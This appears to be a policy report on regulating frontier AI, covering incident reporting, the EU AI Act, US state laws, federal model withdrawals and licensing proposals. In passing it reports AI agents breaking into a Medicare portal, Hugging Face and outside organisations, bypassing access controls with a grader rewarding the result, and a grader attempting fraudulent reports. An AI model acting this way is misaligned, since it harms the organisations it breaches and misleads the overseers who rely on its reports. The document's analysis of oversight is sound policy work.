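Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay, because such deadlines normally run from when a company learns of an incident. A 24-hour deadline would have saved about four weeks between August and September. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when apparently nobody at OpenAI knew, or the nine days the warning took to pass through the Australian government.

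Better monitoring could shorten the longest part. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The system it described in August is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious kind of alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Much of this checking relies on other AI models, which also make mistakes. In one of the June cases, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, and the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Rewarding such answers can train the model to break in again. On 6 October, a grader tried to file fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

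Reporting rules must also define what counts as an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for other serious harm. When OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts, the event did not fit neatly into either category. But such a near miss may be the best warning of a worse failure, as the United crew's narrow escape near Dulles was in 1974.

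*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would define incidents to include near misses. Before release, a developer would write a safety case about threats to national security. After release, it would have to report any event that weakens a claim in that case to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If the developer had claimed that agents cannot reach the internet, an agent reaching it would be an incident even if it did no damage. The agency could then investigate the model and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness, much as aviation regulators order repairs to a whole fleet. The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed the Medicare breach. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal models too, and OpenAI's record suggests they should.

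Under its own rules, announced in September, OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they need no further investigation and within 12 if they need a little. Complex cases involving third parties take longer and have no fixed deadline. The Medicare breach would probably be one of these, so the time limits are weakest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. Any employee can flag a case and appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure. Unlike a pilot who reports to NASA, though, the employee is still reporting to the company whose conduct is in question.

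### Approving a model that keeps changing

The practical objection to repeated approval is that developers update their models too often for reviews to keep up. If a review takes three months and a new version appears every month, each version will be three versions out of date by the time it is approved. Internal models can change daily. Delay can also make people less safe, because a weakness in a safeguard stays open while the developer waits for permission to repair it.

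Makers of medical devices had the same complaint about software that improves with new data. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and how the changes could affect patients. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might retrain a program that detects fractures in X-rays on images from a new type of scanner, provided the program still detects at least as many fractures in a fixed set of test images. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to detect tumours, would normally need a new review.

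A similar plan for a frontier model could let the developer strengthen filters immediately, and retrain the model within set limits if the retrained version passes agreed tests. The developer would need new approval to give the model new kinds of tools, let it work unsupervised for longer or allow it to launch training runs. ControlAI's licensing scheme is a partial example, since it would automatically approve applications built on a licensed model if they do not significantly increase its capabilities.

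The comparison's main weakness is that frontier models are general-purpose. A fracture detector has one purpose, and its makers can measure how well it performs. An update that makes a frontier model better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into computers, so the tests in the plan would have to cover dangerous abilities that the developer did not mean to change.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the plan allows an update without review if it raises the model's score on hacking exercises by no more than three percentage points. If the developer compares each version with the one before, ten updates that each add two points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering a review. If the developer has to compare each version with the last one the regulator reviewed, the second update triggers a review. Kwon and Casper find a gap in current rules, which let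 developers decide when a change is large enough to matter.

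## Staged checks and acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two tracks. One covers systems whose use makes them "high-risk", such as software that helps decide whom to hire or that controls a safety device in a lift. The other covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones. Companies on both tracks must assess risks and make sure they are acceptable, but the Act does not give a figure for acceptable risk.

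### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The Act calls this company the provider. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers recruitment systems because they can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a minor job, such as preparing material for a human to assess. Software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But under *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems*, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking applicants by their personal data is profiling. Providers classify their own systems, and those that claim the exemption must document their reasons and register the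 system.

The provider then sets up a risk management system. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both normal use and misuse. The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider chooses these thresholds and might, for example, let the tool wrongly reject up to 5 percent of qualified applicants. If the tool screens 200,000 qualified people a year, that limit allows 10,000 wrongful rejections. A competitor screening the same number could set the limit at 10 percent, which would allow 20,000.

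The Act does not set a confidence level for the tests either. If the test data include only 100 qualified applicants from an ethnic minority and the tool rejects five of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for that group's true rejection rate runs from under 2 percent to over 11 percent.

Before selling the tool, the provider has to compile technical documentation that covers its purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. For a hiring tool, the provider does this alone. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it checks its own quality management system, compares the documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring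 plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, and enters the tool in an EU database. The provider must complete these stages before sale, but no official has to approve them.

The same self-assessment suffices for most of Annex III, including systems that grade exams or assess loan applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition. Providers of biometric systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products, unless they have fully applied official European standards. Outside bodies also check AI in products that already need such a check, including many medical devices. A notified body examines the documentation and the quality system, and under the European Commission's *Annex VII* it then monitors the quality system. The Commission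 can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new act of parliament, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### After the sale

The provider has to keep collecting data on how the tool performs, and it normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. For a hiring tool, such an incident could be a breach of discrimination law. Employers must assign a competent person to oversee the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public employers also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until January 2027.

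A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. If a hiring tool keeps learning from new job applications, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial. American regulators approve similar plans for future changes to medical software, but nobody outside the company approves the plan for a hiring tool. The provider also decides whether a change is substantial, much as the operator of the San Onofre nuclear plant decided that its new steam generators did not need a full review. An employer that substantially modifies the tool takes on the provider's duties.

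National authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a tool off the market. They can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many countries have been slow to set up these authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

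### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

Providers do not have to do any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament (2026) adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the rules will now apply to Annex III uses, including hiring, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. A privately used hiring tool already on the market by 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly.

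Lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write these technical standards, called harmonised standards, at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked the bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. That standard covers quality management, so it concerns how a company organises its work rather than how much risk its product may carry.

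Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The criticism is fair for the hiring tool, whose provider will face almost the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

### Who judges that a risk is acceptable

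Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. For a hiring tool, the provider judges first, and an authority or a court may disagree later, probably after a complaint. For facial recognition, a notified body may review the provider's judgement before the system is sold.

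The article requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than Britain's ALARP duty, because it does not excuse a provider from a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. But another paragraph calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures, and a third limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. A provider could therefore argue that the article does not cover risks that providers cannot reasonably reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system.

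In 2023, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino criticised an earlier draft for requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They called this unworkable and preferred a reasonableness test that weighs costs and benefits openly. They also argued that a company's judgement about other people's rights lacks legitimacy unless regulators give detailed guidance and the people affected have a say. The final text replaced "possible" with "technically feasible" but left the second objection largely unanswered; for example, an applicant whom the software rejects has no part in deciding how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

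Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that standards bodies would end up making such value judgements, although companies dominate them and civil society groups can rarely afford to take part. The risk management standard is still in preparation and may not set a limit on acceptable risk. Its counterpart for medical devices, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk before they evaluate a device, but explicitly leaves the level to them. A similar standard for AI would prevent a provider from choosing its limit after seeing the test results, but two providers could still choose very different limits.

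### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread across the EU's market and society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission estimated that such training costs tens of millions of euros. The training run described earlier, with 20,000 chips, would exceed the threshold in about two weeks.

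The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. The provider can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may reject the argument, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

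Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that has not signed must still comply with the Act and show how it does so. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

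### Risk tiers under the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than the current model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what it would do if a later model reached it.

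The company also writes, and must justify, its own criteria for which safeguards make the risk acceptable at each tier. When it applies these criteria, it must include a safety margin for errors in its tests, for safeguards that attackers may get around, and for abilities that may improve later. Suppose a tier begins when a model can solve half of a set of hacking exercises, and a new model solves 42 percent. If better tools and prompts have typically added ten percentage points within a year of release, the company should treat the model as already in that tier. The Code does not specify the size of the margin.

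Checks recur throughout a model's life.

| When | What a signatory has to do |
|---|---|
| At trigger points that it sets itself, such as an amount of training computation or wider access for users | Run quick tests, often automated ones |
| Before release in the EU | Complete a full risk assessment, usually with independent evaluators, and report to the Commission's AI Office |
| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Update the report, unless the model has not changed or a newer one is about to replace it |
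| When its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Reassess the risk and update the report |

If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. Depending on the case, it must withhold the model, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on sale, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This goes further than most companies' own policies. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, but as a signatory it still may not proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable by its own criteria.

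The Code's hold point is nevertheless weaker than a nuclear one, because the company writes the criteria, applies them, and can revise them as long as it tells the AI Office. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Office receives the company's report, often at about the same time as the public gets the model, and can then object. The Code also has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's briefing, following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

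### The Commission's first months of enforcement

Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, access a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

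The maximum fine, three percent of a year's turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. A developer that expects a two-month delay to cost more than that could choose to risk the fine, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger deterrent. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

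So far the AI Office has only asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It then asked about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and about tests in which an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and made formal requests. Uuk's newsletter adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

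Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could take much longer, because draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose one. Each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

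The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Officials could reply that a provider must still assess the risks of a model it intends to sell, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code supports that reading, since signatories agreed to assess risk throughout development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the Act. If the companies' lawyers are right, the EU's powers begin at release, which is too late to prevent the kind of harm that prompted the investigation.

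### Paperwork without a measured standard?

Levy and Perl's criticism of the Act fits the hiring tool well. A provider can complete every document and still sell a tool that wrongly rejects twice as many people as a competitor's. The problem is worse for frontier models, because the companies' tiers are defined mostly in words and outsiders see only summaries of the reports. Uuk summarises an open letter from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results.

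Defenders of the Act's flexibility can reply that estimates of the risk from frontier models are still too uncertain to check against a numerical limit. A limit written into the Act would also be slow to correct. The Commission could avoid that delay by putting limits in guidance, as the FAA did with its limit of one in a billion.

The case for waiting is much weaker for hiring tools, where errors are frequent enough to measure. Under a test American employment regulators adopted in 1978, officials generally treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A tool that shortlists 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women has a ratio of 0.7 and fails. The test is crude, since small samples can distort the result and it ignores whether the rejected applicants were qualified, but an employer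 and an inspector can both calculate it in minutes. European standards could include similar thresholds for hiring, lending and exam grading by December 2027 without settling how to measure the risk of extinction.

For frontier models, the Commission could start by requiring companies to state the probability they mean when they call a risk acceptable. Signatories to the Code are already asked to estimate how likely and severe each harm is, but they can do so in words rather than numbers. The AI Office receives the full frameworks of several competing developers, so it can compare their tiers and safety margins and ask the company with the loosest ones to justify the difference.

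## Who can stop a frontier model in the United States, and on what grounds

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish and follow safety plans. Federal officials have gone further without any new law, using export controls and private requests to keep models off the market.

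### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

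The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, but the law sets only the severity and describes the risk as "foreseeable and material". Developers choose their own thresholds and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state cannot block the model, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

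New York came closer to setting a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

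According to the report, AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad ones, while waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. The law's weak point is its definition of an incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified.

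None of the three laws defines an acceptable level of risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, objects to this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, pointing out that a published framework can still be inadequate. Anthropic supported the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI now advances too quickly for transparency alone to be enough.

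### Two models withdrawn in June

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to share safety test results with the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that he brought back a voluntary version on 2 June 2026. The new order asks developers of the most capable models to give the government access up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement.

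On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic then switched the models off for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality. Anthropic said officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on sale carried the same risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that the complaint had come from the chief executive of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells its own models.

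Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose. They govern which foreigners may have a technology, but a model that helps people make weapons is just as dangerous in American hands. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, though a company can still challenge an order as unconstitutional. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) similarly complains that the order of 2 June relies on broad presidential discretion to avoid ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

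In August the White House met the leading companies and agreed on a more detailed voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the framework was being kept secret. By mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release it.

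The table compares this arrangement with the licensing of a reactor.

| Feature | Nuclear reactors | Frontier models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Set by statute | None on paper |
| Criteria for approval | Published | Secret |
| Reasons for a refusal | On the public record | Known mainly from what the company discloses |
| Appeal | To the commissioners, then a federal court | Very limited for export controls, and no formal route for a private request |
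| Power to stop an operator | Refuse, suspend or revoke a licence | Export controls and informal pressure |

The government can stop a model, which is the most important power of a licensing authority, but that power lacks limits. Developers cannot design models to meet criteria they have never seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted to prevent harm or to punish a company they disliked. Some secrecy is justified, because a full list of tests would help attackers and might reveal classified information. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its licensing criteria while keeping confidential the details of the attacking force that nuclear plants must repel.

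The unpredictability has changed some minds in the industry. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some executives who had bet on Trump's hands-off approach now miss the kind of regulation Biden favoured. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Olaizola Rosenblat thinks the order of 2 June contains most of the structure a workable law would need, and that its main fault is being voluntary.

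### A "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, and bring in outside assessors. A committee of each company's board is to review reports on these controls.

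The commitment came with no means of enforcement. Trump praised the companies for policing themselves and, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the commitment "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Self-regulation has sometimes worked, as with the nuclear industry's own inspections. But nuclear plants also have a government regulator that can shut them down, and AI companies have no equivalent with published powers.

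Lawsuits may put more pressure on developers than the commitment does. OpenAI faces a class action in California over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that a company cannot excuse computer crime by saying its model acted autonomously. A court could award damages for such a breach, but damages are a poor remedy for a disaster that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the developer.

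### Three proposals for a law

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law, and ARI later published its own blueprint. All three proposals would involve the government's AI testers, but they differ on what should happen when a tester finds something dangerous. OpenAI's would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that already tests models with the developers' consent.

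| | Anthropic | OpenAI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure | Developers of models of at least 10²⁶ FLOP that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
| Timing | Risk reports every six months, and a report when a more capable model is released | Before public release, once CAISI has the capacity | At critical points in development, internal use and release |
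| Examiner | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later the government | CAISI, with yearly private audits | Government staff, perhaps later helped by accredited private firms |
| Power to block | Yes, on listed grounds | No | Yes |
| Court review | Several options, including making the agency sue | Not specified, since CAISI cannot refuse a release | A court must approve any emergency order that lasts beyond a short period |

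Anthropic's and ARI's rules would cover different companies. Anthropic's would cover an established developer that trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but ARI's would not. Only ARI's would cover a new company with little revenue and a research budget of $700 million that spends $400 million on a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If danger depends on the model rather than the company's size, Anthropic's rules have the larger gap, because a small company could train a very capable model without being covered.

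OpenAI's plan requires CAISI to test a model before release and to recommend safeguards. The developer must publish the findings and say how it responded, but it may release the model whatever CAISI finds, or if CAISI misses its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this makes the requirement weakest when CAISI has the most models to test. If CAISI had four teams and each needed six weeks per model, it could test about 35 models a year. If five developers each submitted one model a month, about 25 of the 60 would reach the public untested.

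Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead of releasing the model automatically. OpenAI reasonably wants some deadline, because a regulator could otherwise block a model by never finishing the review. An extension with a final date would also address that concern. Khan's more basic objection is that disclosure and later liability cannot undo a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let the agency fine a developer, ban it from releasing further models until it corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic offers lawmakers a choice of protections against abuse.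 They could require the agency to go to court for every sanction, with a temporary order allowed in an emergency. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk.

Under that last option, if the developer and its evaluator both overlooked a danger that the agency's own experts had found, the agency could do nothing as long as the paperwork was in order. "Significant risk" is also not defined numerically, so two evaluators could agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether the agency may act.

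Anthropic's position became less clear in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates protested.

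ARI gives the government the largest role. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework, covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. Government examiners would check whether each framework meets the standards and whether the developer follows it. Some would supervise a developer continuously, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest banks. Developers would also report how much of their AI research is automated, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change.

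The regulator could revise the standards but never lower the level of safety they provide. This would prevent retreats like Anthropic's when it dropped its promise to pause. It could also make the first standards hard to correct if they were based on little evidence and proved too strict. ARI would allow looser technical rules if the safety margin stayed the same, but nobody can yet measure that margin well. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would give lawmakers a chance to fix such mistakes.

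Senior officials named in the law could order a developer to stop training, using or selling a model to address dangers that the standards miss. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent.

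The details of these plans would have mattered in the June withdrawal. Under ARI's rules, the government would have had until 15 June to go to court with its evidence about Fable 5, and a narrow weakness that other models shared might not have been enough. Under Anthropic's strictest option, a complaint from another company would not have been a ground for action, and OpenAI's evaluator would have had no power to intervene. A law based on any of these plans would also have to limit the use of export controls against AI models, or officials who disliked the law's safeguards could use those controls again, as they did in June.

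The plans also differ on state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that this could remove working laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them. Anthropic would accept a limited federal override only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal. ARI would let companies satisfy a state rule by complying with a federal one, but only if the federal rule protected the public at least as well.

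### Choosing the evaluator

Private evaluators have a conflict of interest because they are paid by the developer they judge. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict when they certified the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. A developer that can choose among evaluators can also look for a lenient one, a practice Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping".

Honest evaluators do not solve the problem if the developer can pick among their results. Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw and that any evaluator has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If the government assigns one evaluator, the model passes one time in five. If the developer can quietly try five evaluators and publish the most favourable report, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is

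1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or about two in three.

This assumes that the evaluators make independent mistakes. If they all use the same tests, a developer gains less from trying more evaluators, but the evaluators are also more likely to share a blind spot.

Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. It would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with the developer. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer, and rotate the staff. The government would choose one of the two firms that examine each area of risk, even if private firms took over most of the checks.

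Good evidence for such measures comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied the private auditors who measured factories' pollution. Under the usual system, in which each factory hired its own auditor, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Auditors paid by AI developers have the same incentive to please their clients, but rechecks would catch fewer false reports in AI because judging whether a model could help build a weapon is far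 harder than measuring smoke.

Khan questions whether the United States needs a private market for outside assessors. They are useful when a government has too many products to check itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could probably start sooner, would not depend on developers' fees, and could use classified information about weapons. ARI agrees for the first years but expects the workload to grow as developers use more models internally.

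*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Few qualified auditors exist, and the developers will choose and pay their own.

### Should AI have its own FAA or FDA?

Several prominent researchers and executives want the government to require approval for dangerous models, as it does for aircraft and drugs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint withholds that power from CAISI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party tests in a system modelled on the FAA. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024) argues that governments must be ready to license the development of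 exceptionally capable models and to halt it if dangerous abilities appear. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, wrote the paper with 24 others.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argues more generally for caution in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). He writes that when regulators cannot estimate probabilities, and the worst outcome of one option is catastrophic, they may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case. He adds that they should not do so if it means giving up very large benefits, and AI's supporters expect such benefits.

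One objection is that the companies would come to control the agency. CAISI needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked for the developers or hope to. OpenAI's plan also has CAISI develop its methods together with the companies. Khan points out that whoever writes the test for a dangerous ability decides, in effect, what counts as dangerous. Cooling-off periods and published methods reduce this risk. Funding does too, because an agency with too few experts of its own has to take the companies' word for technical facts. A House draft in June implied a budget for CAISI of about $100 million a year, while the FDA spends about $7 billion.

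Critics on the right worry more about political abuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said Anthropic had invited government control by campaigning for it, but also condemned the June order as an escalation in the politicisation of AI. A president with a licensing agency could reward friendly companies and delay others. The danger is real, but the order showed that a president can already do this without a licensing law. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make favouritism harder than it is now. Where Congress puts the regulator also matters, because a Commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss would struggle to resist White House pressure.

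A licence can also protect the companies that already have one. If a review costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that earns $100 million. Coverage thresholds exempt small companies at first, but Khan compares the reviews to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Congress could fund the reviews from taxes or charge fees in proportion to revenue. Either would lower the barrier, although a start-up would still lose more from a delay than a rival with other products to sell.

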